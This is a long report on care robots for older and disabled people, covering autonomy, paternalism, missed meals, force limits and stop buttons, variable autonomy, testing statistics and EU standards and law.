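Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, ask whether readers would like to be cared for only by robots. Two years earlier, in *Granny and the robots*, they warned that such care could reduce older people's human contact and freedom.

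Amanda Sharkey partly answered this objection herself. As Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe her later work on dignity, she accepted that a robot would not be rude to someone because it was tired or overworked, as human carers sometimes are. She was concerned about people who are looked after mainly by robots and have no access to human company. The objection therefore applies much less to a robot that helps between visits than to one that replaces them. Someone whose carer comes for 15 minutes each morning would usually be alone at noon anyway.

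*Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) considers a robot that restrains someone for their own safety by stopping them from leaving a building. The robot protects a person who cannot judge the danger, but it also overrides that person's decision. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argue that respect for autonomy has limits for human helpers too. In an example they take from the Sharkeys, a mentally competent person asks a lifting robot to lower them over the side of a high balcony. A human helper would refuse, so a robot that refuses is no more restrictive than the human.

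This reply works for the balcony but not for the door. A robot that refuses to lower a man over a balcony leaves him where he was, but one that blocks the front door stops him from doing something he could have done without it. A nurse who stops him at the door can find out that he only wants some air and walk around the garden with him. He can also persuade her that she is wrong. Restraint is therefore a poor job to automate, even when it is justified. A robot can tell a nurse that he is at the door and let her decide what to do.

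Machines can also restrain people without anyone intending it. A caregiver in Suzhou, China, told Li about a toileting robot that a company had brought to her nursing home to try out. Users had to lie still, and the machine rubbed against their skin. It worked so badly that the staff did the job themselves. A resident might well prefer a machine to a stranger, but only if the machine is comfortable and lets her move.

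### What carers might lose

According to Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, the philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that people develop the skills of care, and become empathic, by caring for others. If robots did most of the washing and feeding, new nurses and relatives might get too little practice at noticing fear or pain in someone's face.

But care can also wear people down. A nurse probably learns little about compassion from her fortieth lift of the week, and a back injury could end her career. It would also be odd to make a resident accept human help he doesn't want so that his carer can become more empathic. Vallor's point is more convincing as a reason for a home to have its staff still lift, wash and feed some residents, preferably those who want human help. The staff will need those skills when a robot breaks down.

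Some workers share the worry about losing skills. For *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, Retzer and Niessen (2026) interviewed 20 German-speaking workers in late 2024. Ten worked at two care facilities, and the others in hospitality or manufacturing. The care workers expected the least robot autonomy of the three groups. They largely agreed that robots should not do medical care or nursing in the strict sense, but could imagine them doing laundry, lifting, running errands and patrolling the corridors. Some thought the money would be better spent on making care jobs more attractive.

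Their boundary differs from Sparrow and Sparrow's. The care workers also suggested that robots could entertain patients and relieve loneliness, and one described a woman with dementia who is happy whenever she can talk to someone. But Retzer and Niessen report that participants wanted humans to remain responsible for emotional tasks. The workers may have disagreed with each other or seen entertainment as different from emotional care.

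"Limited autonomy" also meant different things at different stages of a task. Some participants, particularly in care, wanted a robot to do nothing until someone gave it an order. But once a person had made the decision, most participants would let the robot carry it out largely by itself. Retzer and Niessen place this near level 8 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine acts and reports only when someone asks. Their example comes from a manufacturing worker, so it is less certain that care workers would go that far. The care workers also wanted a reliable record of everything the robot did during a shift, an alarm for emergencies and the right to refuse to work with the robot.

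None of the 20 workers interviewed had relevant experience of working with robots. One of the care facilities had tested a robot arm but never put it into use. The interviews show workers' initial views, which could change in either direction after a few months with a real machine.

### When help becomes paternalism

Many disabled people do not see a helper's absence as a loss. Henry Evans valued his hours without a caregiver beside him, and both home testers of the FEAST feeding robot felt more in control with it than with a caregiver. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe defend such preferences, arguing that someone may reasonably prefer a machine that enables them to get up over a compassionate person who helps them do it.

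According to *On Healthcare Robots* (2021), older adults prefer robots for housework and for finding and fetching things, but not for bathing or grooming. This is a reason for a care home not to make robot bathing the default. But it is weak evidence of what a man of 40 with a spinal injury would want after a decade of being washed by strangers, so the home still has to ask him.

*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) examines what happens when others decide for disabled people. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices against their will for their own good. It is *ableist* when the only justification is that the person has a disability. The researchers call it *robot-mediated* when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who does not know its purpose or does not want it. They avoid the term "robot paternalism" because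 people designed the robot's behaviour.

A robot can be paternalistic in its purpose or in its methods. A woman may not want a robot to try to improve her diet, or she may welcome its recipes but object when it records her routines and alerts her every time she departs from the plan. Asking her once whether she wants "help with healthy eating" would not reveal the second objection.

Ghosh and colleagues' main example is María, who has trouble with her memory, vision and balance after a stroke. She lives alone and refuses both a nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son, Matthew, lives several hours away and offers her a robot that would send him alerts about her health, but she doesn't want it. Pressing her to accept the robot would be paternalistic, and so would each alert it sent without her consent. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that María and Matthew decide together, but don't say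 what should happen if the two cannot agree.

If María understands the risk of another stroke, her refusal should stand, just as it would if she turned down an operation. Matthew could still offer something narrower, such as a button that calls him only when she presses it. The button would not help if she lost consciousness, and both of them should know that before she chooses it. If she no longer understands the risk, the argument for alerts is stronger. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a decision, and mention dementia and safety as an example.

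The paper's definition of paternalism is broad. A robot that reminds a man with advanced dementia to drink would count as paternalistic if he cannot understand why it does so, though few people would object to the reminder. The definition is therefore more useful for identifying when a robot's behaviour needs justifying than for deciding whether it is wrong. The paper is also a short workshop contribution, and the researchers had not tested its framework or its planned checklist.

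The same objection can apply to keeping robots out of some care. A care home that allows only people to bathe residents overrides any resident who would rather use a machine, and it also does so for the resident's own good. Disabled people who worked with Savage and Curran (2023) began by asking what robots could do in daily life, but became more interested in rights and in who controls a robot's design, purpose and data. A list of forbidden tasks drawn up without disabled people would not settle who has that control.

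### A robot that motivates but does not decide

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed 23 people at a Swiss nursing home (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. For each part of the robot's job, participants chose the three values that mattered most from a set of 14 cards.

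The groups disagreed about how the robot should respond to a resident who did not want to go to therapy. Every group except the residents stressed that it should first try to motivate the person. One relative said that it "should motivate but not decide". The other two wanted it to show some authority, though politely. But all the groups agreed that a resident's refusal should prevail. Therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about refusals.

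Motivating people well is difficult. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, then judge whether another sentence or two might help. She doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. If it can't, it will give up too early on some people and pester others.

Residents and caregivers disagreed about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One did not want to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to "burden" it too much. She may have thought the robot was needed elsewhere. But if she was trying to spare its feelings, she was giving up help because of a false belief, which is a small example of the harm that concerns Sparrow and Sparrow. Caregivers worried that some residents cannot judge the danger and might have an accident or get lost. One caregiver put safety first in that situation.

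Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and then notify staff. This respects the resident, but it protects her only if someone can reach the corridor before she falls. Staff could agree a plan in advance with residents who fall often, such as having a carer meet them after therapy, so that the robot does not have to make a difficult judgement at the door.

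These views come from a single home and concern a planned robot, and five residents cannot represent everyone in care. But Zhong and Schmiedel describe similar findings from focus groups of older adults and caregivers, who also put a person's autonomy first except when safety was at risk. In another study, researchers asked medical staff and caregivers about a camera for detecting falls in an older person's bathroom. Medical staff wanted to stop filming when the person asked, while caregivers thought they needed to keep watching to do their job. A design change can sometimes remove part of a conflict that people could not settle by argument. In this case, the researchers used the answers to design software that analyses the position of the person's joints without storing the camera images.

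### A resident refuses her lunch

Suppose a woman of 86 lives in a care home and makes her own decisions. A robot brings her fish for lunch, returns 40 minutes later and detects a full plate. It asks whether she has finished, and she says yes. The robot can record that she has not eaten, but not why. She may feel sick, have a sore mouth, dislike fish, be fasting or be too sad to eat.

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
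|---|---|---|
| Remind her | She forgot the meal | It becomes nagging if she has already refused |
| Persuade her | She lacks a fact or would like another dish | The robot wears her down or plays on her feelings |
| Tell staff | The refusal may be a sign of illness or distress | She feels watched, or staff receive too many alerts to read |
| Act alone | She is choking or does not respond, and needs help at once | The robot overrides a decision that was hers |

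One reminder is reasonable because she might have fallen asleep or been absorbed in a television programme, but once she has refused, a second reminder gives her no new information.

The robot could then ask whether she would like something else. If a nurse has entered it in her care plan, the robot could also tell her that her afternoon tablets may upset an empty stomach. Both responses leave the decision with her. The robot should not claim to be disappointed or tell her that her daughter will be upset. It also needs a fixed limit on how often it tries, because it never gets tired and cannot reliably tell when to stop. One offer of another dish is probably enough.

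Telling staff is the most useful response, since a nurse can look at the resident's mouth, ask how she is feeling and find out whether she has eaten anything else. A carer collecting the tray would have seen the full plate, so if a robot takes it away without reporting this, the home loses information it used to get without extra work. Reporting only on request would be a bad setting for meals, even if it works well for the laundry.

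How quickly the robot reports a missed meal should depend on the resident's situation. One missed lunch may need only a note for the next shift, but if she misses several in a row, a nurse should see her the same day. If she has already taken insulin for the meal, the robot should call a nurse immediately, because her blood sugar could fall dangerously low.

Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that a robot ask for consent before it tells caregivers that a resident is unwell. For missed meals, it would be better to explain the reporting and agree on it with the resident when she first gets the robot. If the robot asked every time, a resident who was becoming confused could keep saying no and hide a week without food. A message to her daughter needs separate permission, as María's case shows.

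Some actions a robot might take on its own are much more serious than others. Bringing a person soup that she did not ask for is a minor intrusion. Stirring a food supplement into her tea without telling her would be robot-mediated paternalism, because she would not know what the robot was doing. Moving a fork to her mouth after she has refused would be force, and no level of reliability would make it acceptable. But if she is choking or does not respond, the robot should call for help at once, without waiting for anyone's approval.

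If a man with advanced dementia turns his head away from the food, the robot should withdraw, then call a carer sooner than it would for the woman, because he cannot explain what is wrong. He might eat 20 minutes later if someone he knows sits down and eats with him. If the robot cleared the table after his first refusal and recorded the meal as finished, he could go hungry even though he never decided not to eat.

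## Building limits into the robot and testing them

A care home may decide that a feeding robot must withdraw when a resident turns his head away, but the rule protects him only if the robot's design enforces it. Some limits are part of the hardware, some are separate programs that check the planning software, and others depend on a person paying attention. These differences matter most when the planning software makes a bad decision.

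| Limit | Does it hold if the planning software is wrong? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light body, weak motors, short reach | Yes | The robot gently delivers the wrong tablets |
| Force cut-off in the motor controls | Yes, if the planner cannot change it | The sensor fails, or the cut-off is too high for fragile skin |
| Slowing down near obstacles | Yes, if it runs separately | The sensor misses the obstacle |
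| Locked cupboard or room | Yes | Someone leaves it unlocked |
| List of permitted actions and places | Only if a separate program enforces it | The robot chooses the wrong item on the list |
| Confirmation by a person | Only if the person reads the request | Approving becomes a habit |
| Stop button | Only if someone notices the problem and can reach the button | The button is broken |

### Force, speed and reach

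In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested a Stretch robot for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia. Sleeves on his forearms detected faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists, and software turned them into commands. A steering error brought the robot's arm and wrist into contact with his torso but did not injure him. Stretch's motors stop a joint when it meets too much resistance, whether a person or a program ordered the movement.

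The robot also slowed its wheels near obstacles:

speed multiplier = (distance from sensor to obstacle − distance from sensor to robot's edge) ÷ slowdown distance

The multiplier stays between 0 and 1. With a slowdown distance of 30 cm, for example, an obstacle 15 cm from the robot's edge halves the robot's speed. This protection covered only the wheeled base. The man had to watch the arm and wrist, the parts that touched him, through cameras. Buyers should ask which parts of a robot each safety feature covers.

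One task may need several force limits. The feeding arm that Nanavati and colleagues built stops at one newton near the face, but it allows four newtons in most other movements and about 50 when the fork pushes into food. With a one-newton limit throughout, the fork could hardly pierce a carrot. The drawback is that the robot must track which step it is on. The designers also set virtual walls around the workspace and a protected zone around the person and wheelchair, and the arm's planned movements must avoid both.

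Weaker robots are also less useful. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot with an arm. It can carry 6 kg and walk at up to 1.3 metres per second. The paper argues that Stretch is too weak to open doors or carry heavy objects, although the man in the 12-day trial opened doors with his. Greater strength and speed make a collision worse. Doubling a robot's weight doubles its kinetic energy, and doubling its speed quadruples it. A strong robot can slow down near people only if it detects them, whereas a weak motor limits the robot's force even when the sensors fail.

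### Permitted actions and confirmations

The four-legged robot uses ChatGPT to interpret spoken requests, but the language model can only choose a destination. It receives the request and a list of objects the robot has mapped in the home, and it must either name one of them or report failure. If the user says he feels like a healthy snack, it can choose an apple from the list. Separate software plans a route around obstacles, and the user then steers the arm to pick up the apple.

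Such a list prevents absurd actions, but the robot can still make a wrong choice. In one run, the voice software misheard the user and the robot walked to the wrong object. This did no harm, but it might have if the robot had been fetching medicine and could pick up the bottle by itself. A care home that wants to keep a robot away from controlled drugs should leave them off the list and also lock the cupboard.

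A robot should ask for confirmation before it does something nobody can undo, such as throwing food away, handing over tablets or sending a picture to a relative. It doesn't need to ask before fetching a cardigan, because it can take the cardigan back. The robot should name and show the object instead of just asking "Continue?", so the user can check what it is about to do. For example, it could show a carton of milk and ask, "Throw away this milk, dated 3 May?" If nobody answers, it should leave the milk where it is.

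### A stop that the person can reach

Stretch has a stop button on its head that lets a researcher or caregiver cut power to the motors. The man in the 12-day trial could not move his hands, so he needed another way to stop it. He could switch off gesture control by voice, and on planned routes between rooms the robot moved only while he kept signalling. Requiring a continuous signal also protects someone who faints or falls asleep, but it takes constant effort.

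A robot should need stronger evidence of a command to start moving than to stop. The software in that trial acted on a gesture only if at least six of 11 consecutive readings agreed, which took about a quarter to half a second. This filtering cut false commands from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right. The delay is sensible before a movement starts, but a stop command should skip it, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few seconds.

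Scheidemann and colleagues gave their user a button under his chin that cancelled everything the robot was doing. Jonathan Ko, who tested the feeding arm at home, also had a stop button within reach, but the button, his mouth joystick and his laptop left the arm so little room that he compared its movements to "threading a needle". The people setting up such a robot should check that the arm can move around the button. They should also check that the button works, because the emergency stop failed once in the campus trial of the same arm. Testing the button before every meal takes only a few seconds.

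### A safe state when something fails

The feeding arm has a "watchdog", a small program that checks 60 times a second whether the force sensor and stop button are connected and whether anyone has pressed the button. If all is well, it sends the arm an all-clear. The arm stops if it receives no all-clear for half a second, so it also stops if the program crashes or the connection is lost. Half a second may be short enough for a slow arm, but a robot walking at 1.3 metres per second would travel 65 cm in that time.

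Stopping is not always safe. A hoist that loses power should hold the person in place and let a carer lower them by hand. A delivery robot should stop outside the doorway and keep its medicine drawer locked. A reminder robot should continue with its stored schedule and tell the family it is offline. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026) presents a wearable robotic hand that opens when the user shakes their head. This quickly releases a spray bottle, but it would be a poor emergency stop if the hand were holding hot soup.

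Designers also need to know which functions depend on the internet. Scheidemann and colleagues left out voice control when they entered their robot in a competition, partly because it needed a stable connection to ChatGPT. A care robot's stop and force limits should run on board so that they work without a connection.

A log helps people find out why an accident happened. It should record each command and who gave it, the level of autonomy at the time, what the robot detected, and every stop or refused action. It doesn't need to record everything said in the home. The four-legged robot's software, for example, saves a spoken sentence only after it detects the robot's name, Donkey.

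### Changing the level during use

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on systems whose level of autonomy changes during use. It classifies the systems by who starts a change, what changes, whether designers set the changes in advance, and what triggers them.

The person, the robot or both may be able to change the level of autonomy. The review describes an experiment in which people performed better and had less work when both could change it than when only the person could, but it took place in a simulated environment. In care, a user should be able to take control whenever it is safe to do so, but the robot should not hand over control until someone has agreed to take it.

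*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) expresses a similar idea mathematically. A person who has control gives it up only by mutual agreement, but can override the robot when the robot has control. In a simplified version with single numbers, the robot keeps control as long as

expected benefit of human control < H ÷ p

H is a penalty the designer sets, and p is the person's tendency to override the robot. If H is 10, the threshold is 20 for someone with a p of 0.5 and 100 for someone with a p of 0.1, so the robot keeps control for longer when its user rarely intervenes. This is reasonable if the user is content, but a user may also rarely intervene because she can barely press a switch. A care robot using this rule would need to measure how hard it is for her to object, or it would treat her disability as approval.

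Reinmund and colleagues group the triggers for a change by whether they come from the task, the person, the robot or the surroundings. A feeding robot might ask for help when it reaches the mouth, when the user seems tired, when its camera fails or when someone moves the table. Detecting tiredness means monitoring the user, which may reveal more than she wants to share. Designers can instead fix the level for each step in advance, which makes the robot easier to predict but less able to adapt. The review recommends combining the two approaches. For example, a care home could fix the levels for dangerous steps and let residents adjust the rest.

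When control passes to a person, the robot should tell them. The hand in *One Body, Two Minds* says "grasped" through a headset once it is holding an object securely, and the user then nods to operate the object. One word is enough because the user knows what comes next. A robot stuck in a hallway needs to say more, such as "I've stopped because a chair is in the way. Would you like to steer?"

The person then needs time to notice the message, understand it and respond. Designers should measure how long this takes with the actual user and their usual controls. The man in the campus feeding trial who marked his food by voice usually needed more than 20 seconds to do it, so a ten-second limit would give him no real choice. Ideally, the robot should reach a safe state before it asks, so that there is no deadline. If it cannot wait safely, as when someone is hanging in a hoist, a carer should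 already be there.

### How changes of control go wrong

| Failure | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices a change of level | The user steers while the robot is driving itself, or each waits for the other | Announce every change and keep the current level on display |
| The robot hands over to someone unprepared | A long silence, a wrong first command or an immediate switch back | Stop first, explain the problem and confirm that the person is ready |
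| Someone approves requests without reading them | Approvals within a second, or approval of a deliberately wrong request | Ask less often and show the object |
| Users switch a limit off | The log shows the same limit off day after day | Find out what the limit was preventing them from doing |

The four-legged robot's user, Samuel Kunz, had about 40 hours of training before the Cybathlon 2024, a competition for assistive technology. He used two of the robots, so that one could walk ahead to the next task while he worked with the other. In the second qualifying run, he switched to manual control before a robot had fully reached its position. The automation failed completely, and he had to steer both robots himself. He completed six tasks, compared with eight in the first run. An ordinary user will probably make the same mistake sooner, so the software should either accept an early takeover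 or clearly refuse it.

The chin button could also cause confusion. In the competition it switched control between the two robots, and later, at home, it became the safety override. The change made sense because there was only one robot at home, but people react from habit in an emergency, so a stop button should have the same function everywhere.

Reinmund and colleagues warn that an operator may be unprepared when control returns to them, or may take control when unfit to do so. Both are more likely after long periods of passive supervision, when attention tends to fade. A carer who steps in should therefore see what the robot was trying to do and what went wrong before she has to steer it.

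Some features are safe to switch off. When Ko steered the fork himself instead of relying on the face detector, the force limits stayed on, so he lowered the robot's autonomy without removing a protection. The researcher who relaxed the limit on large rotations in the campus trial did remove a protection. Users should be free to do what Ko did, but only a trained person should be able to relax a safety limit, and the robot should log the change and restore the limit at the end of the meal.

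### Testing from simulation to the home

Simulation is a cheap and safe way to test a robot thousands of times against rare events, such as a child running in front of it. But it cannot reveal problems its designers left out of the model. Of the 28 experiments in Reinmund and colleagues' review, half took place in virtual environments, eleven relied on university students and five on members of the research team. Results from students and researchers are weak evidence of how a tired carer would cope.

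Researchers can deliberately provoke failures in the laboratory. *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016) describes an early test of a feeding robot with five people without disabilities, who rated 82 of 83 feeding attempts as successful. Each participant also did ten things to disrupt the robot, such as pushing its arm, making loud noises or refusing to open their mouth. These disruptions tested the robot's fault detector, which the success rate did not measure. People outside the team should also take part in testing. Kashyap and colleagues note that an occupational therapist unfamiliar with the FEAST feeding system completed a series of tasks to personalise it.

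Nanavati told the University of Washington that testing one component in isolation means controlling everything else about the meal. Supervised home use removes that control. In the 12-day Stretch trial, the software mistook the man's two-coloured cup for its lid, which helped make the task 75 seconds slower than steering by hand. He learned to ask for the "cup with lid" and to put objects where the camera could see them. The researchers added automation gradually, introducing object alignment on day 9 and navigation between rooms on day 11. One of them stayed nearby to stop the robot if needed.

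Problems found at one stage should change the design before the next. *WAFFLE* reports that people testing a feeding robot opened their mouths early because they expected the food to arrive, and accidentally stopped the robot. The developers changed the system before testing it in two people's homes.

The next step is to test the robot with little or no live help from an expert. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) had care providers teach a robot over several visits to a home without live feedback from a robotics specialist. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes an in-home pilot of a socially assistive robot that guides exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The pilot tested whether people could use the robot with minimal help, whether the team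 could monitor and update it remotely, and whether its records reached secure storage. A talking robot is a sensible choice for unsupervised use because it cannot injure someone with a fork, as a feeding robot could.

*Autonomy*, an online introduction to human-robot interaction, describes a useful measure called neglect tolerance, which is how long people can leave a robot unattended. If a robot usually needs help every four hours, it cannot cover an eight-hour night on its own. A home should know this figure, and who will respond when the robot calls for help, before letting the robot run unsupervised. This is in addition to any tests the law requires.

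### Hidden operators

A hidden operator can make a robot seem more autonomous than it is. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a Stretch robot fetched objects for a meal in a simulated kitchen. The robot moved around and communicated by itself, but a person controlled its arm remotely, a method called "Wizard of Oz". The researchers wanted to learn how people with paralysis would like a robot to behave if the technology worked perfectly. The method suits that purpose, but it doesn't show that the robot can pick up the objects by itself.

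An operator who works openly can also be the main reason a trial succeeds. In a British trial reported by the Dutch publication ICT&health, volunteers trained by the researchers used telepresence robots to visit older people two or three times a week for six weeks, keeping them company and guiding them through exercises. The older people became slightly less frail and more confident about going out. This is encouraging for remote volunteering, but it is not evidence that a more autonomous robot would have the same effect.

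Success rates need similar care. The four-legged robot succeeded in 13 of 15 runs at its user's home, in tasks such as fetching a drink and warming up food. In each run the robot walked to objects by itself, while Kunz controlled the arm. Under the researchers' strict and useful rule, a run counted as a failure if anyone had to step in or interrupt the automation, even if Kunz could have finished the task by steering. Buyers should ask how often a robot finishes tasks alone and how often with help, including from a remote operator.

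### How many clean deliveries are enough

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of making an error on every delivery, and the deliveries are independent. The chance that it completes n deliveries without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation holds when the bound is small.

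| Deliveries without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time for one robot at three a day |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 50 | 50 days |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 500 days |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 days, or about five and a half years |

In the invented medicine example, the more autonomous robot made one error in 2,000 deliveries. A home would need about 6,000 error-free deliveries to show that the rate was no higher than 1 in 2,000. For the post, where the invented error rate was 1 in 50, about 150 would be enough.

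Even a reliable robot can fail such a test. A robot with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 6,000 deliveries without an error, and one that errs once in 20,000 deliveries has about a 74% chance. If one error occurs, the home needs about 9,500 deliveries in total, with no second error, to support the same claim.

Published trials are much smaller. The four-legged robot failed in two of 15 runs, so its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 40%. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* reports 16 failures in 444 feeding runs, or 3.6%, which suggests a rate between about 2% and 6%. The causes included a camera fault, false alarms, collisions and a frozen system. The failures in both trials were incomplete runs, not injuries, so neither rate measures how often the robots would hurt someone.

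Real deliveries are also not fully independent. The home learns little about how the robot next door will perform from three trips a day to the same woman, with the same tablets in the same light. A software update can also introduce new errors, so the home should then restart the count for any task the update might affect.

### Fleets, near misses and hard cases

Twenty robots each making three deliveries a day would complete 6,000 deliveries in 100 days. They would also encounter more kinds of rooms and residents than one robot would. But an average across 20 homes can hide one home where poor lighting causes most of the errors, so a supplier should report results for each home. A faulty update can also affect all 20 robots at once, so the supplier should try each update on a few robots first.

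Near misses provide evidence sooner because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a robot picks up a medicine bottle, then a separate scanner checks the label. If the robot picks the wrong bottle once in 100 deliveries and the scanner misses one wrong bottle in 20, the wrong medicine gets through once in 2,000 deliveries. A home could test the robot with about 300 error-free picks and the scanner with 60 deliberately wrong bottles, instead of testing both together over 6,000 deliveries. However, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the mistakes are independent, and a dark cupboard could cause both at once. The method also requires the log to record every wrong bottle that the scanner catches.

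Staging hard cases exposes faults faster than waiting for them to occur in ordinary use. Suppose one delivery in 50 is difficult, for example because two residents share a surname, and the robot gets one in ten of these wrong. Thirty staged cases would have about a 96% chance of exposing the problem. In ordinary use, 30 such cases would take about 1,500 deliveries, or 500 days at three a day. Staged tests don't measure the everyday error rate, and they cover only the difficulties that someone thought of, but a robot that fails them shouldn't start the long count of ordinary deliveries.

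### When to raise or lower the level

A home should raise the robot's level of autonomy for one task and one setting at a time, because a good record of delivering post does not justify letting the robot deliver medicine. Before each increase, the robot should have passed tests on the hard cases and completed a number of error-free runs that reflects how much harm a mistake could do. People should also have responded correctly to a staged failure, and the person receiving care should want the change.

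The home should also check that the higher level of autonomy helps. In the 12-day trial, fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in one manual run and averaged 517 seconds over two automated runs. But the man's time for drinking from a cup fell by about 33 seconds a day even when he steered the robot manually, so practice may explain part of the 30% saving. Alternating the two levels on the same days would give a fairer comparison.

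Lowering the level should take much less evidence than raising it. One wrong tablet reaching a resident is enough to put a carer back in charge of deliveries while someone finds the cause. The level should also drop if carers take over more often, respond to alerts more slowly or approve requests without reading them, even if nobody has come to harm. A change in the resident should also prompt a lower level. If she starts a stronger drug or begins to have trouble swallowing, the same error could do more damage, so last year's clean record no longer justifies the same level.

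## Standards, law and public purchasing

Many of the tests a careful home would run before raising a robot's autonomy are voluntary. The legal minimum depends mainly on what the maker says the robot is for and how the robot could hurt someone. None of the main European or American rules for care robots assigns duties by a numbered level of autonomy, although some EU rules add requirements for machines that work without an operator.

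### Voluntary standards

Standards are technical documents that companies follow by choice, unless a law or a buyer requires them to. The main safety standard for care robots outside medicine is ISO 13482. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014) applies it to three types of robot: mobile servants (which fetch and carry), physical assistants (which help people move) and person carriers. In a consumer brochure, BSI, Britain's standards body, tells makers to assess the risks of each model separately, from battery charging to falling over. BSI adds that the standard does not cover toys, medical robots or ethical issues, so a robot could meet it in full and still leave its user without human company.

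A replacement for the 2014 ISO standard is close. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The 2014 edition was still the published standard in August 2026. The new edition will cover service robots in homes and businesses. BSI explains that the market has split into many types of robot since 2014, each with its own hazards.

The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment is organised by hazard, with clauses on hazards such as batteries, sharp shapes and collisions. One clause covers "autonomous decisions and actions", and it treats a robot's bad decisions much like the other hazards. The maker should first make the design inherently safe, then add safeguards, then give users information, and check that these measures work. According to its published scope, the draft contains no requirements for transporting people, so makers of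 person carriers may need to look elsewhere.

A newer standard, IEC 63310, covers robots for assisted living at home, including those that monitor people or help them communicate and move about. The standard, published in January 2025, sets criteria for how well a robot performs but does not cover safety requirements or medical robots (IEC, 2025). A buyer who is shown an IEC 63310 certificate should therefore still ask about ISO 13482, which covers safety.

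### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The European edition of ISO 13482 includes an annex that maps the standard to the old directive, so following the standard may not prove compliance with the new regulation.

The regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. The break-even rule uses the same two quantities, but under the regulation a maker cannot offset them against the time a robot saves the carer. The maker must remove hazards through design where possible, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings.

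Autonomy matters most in the rules on "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must either stay in an enclosed zone or detect nearby people, pets and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A home robot that brings someone a drink can't be kept in an enclosed zone, so it will need sensors to detect what is around it.

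The machine also needs a supervisory function "where relevant", which lets a person watch it remotely and stop it, start it or move it somewhere safe. The machine must not run while that function is inactive. This suits a warehouse with a control room, but for a woman who lives alone, it could mean that an employee of the maker has to see into her bedroom before the robot may move at night. A maker could argue that supervision is not relevant to a light, slow robot, but the regulation contains no test for deciding this.

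Further requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy:

- They must stay within a defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct them at any time.
- Where relevant, they must tell the operator what they are about to do and why.
- Their software-based safety systems must record safety decisions, and someone must keep the data for a year.

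The first requirement is easy for a reminder robot to meet but much harder for a robot whose language model plans its actions, like the one in the *HomeBody* demonstration. The last requirement helps families less than it seems to, because the records exist only to prove compliance to a national authority. A daughter who wants to know why the robot hit her father has no right to see them under this regulation.

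The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires third-party assessment for six categories, including machine learning with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and braking. But its list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". The rule clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the home, though whether it covers one that stopped learning before it left the factory is arguable. A maker can avoid the question by using a pressure-sensitive bumper with no machine learning, which would often be safer too.

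If a robot has several sets of controls, the rules for remote operation require that using one set locks out the others, except for the stop controls. An employee and an owner therefore cannot steer at the same time, but the owner can always stop the robot. A remotely controlled machine must also stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time, as the Washington feeding arm does.

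Some home robots may fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them, and it does not define "household appliance". A maker might claim that its robot is a household appliance, like a vacuum cleaner. That claim would be weaker if the same robot were sold to a care home. General product safety law would still cover the home version, but it lacks the regulation's detailed rules on autonomous machines.

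### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as recognising emotions from people's faces. Others are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under another EU law. In the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes.

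| Date | What begins to apply to care robots |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 9 December 2026 | New EU product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emotion recognition |
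| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices, and new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

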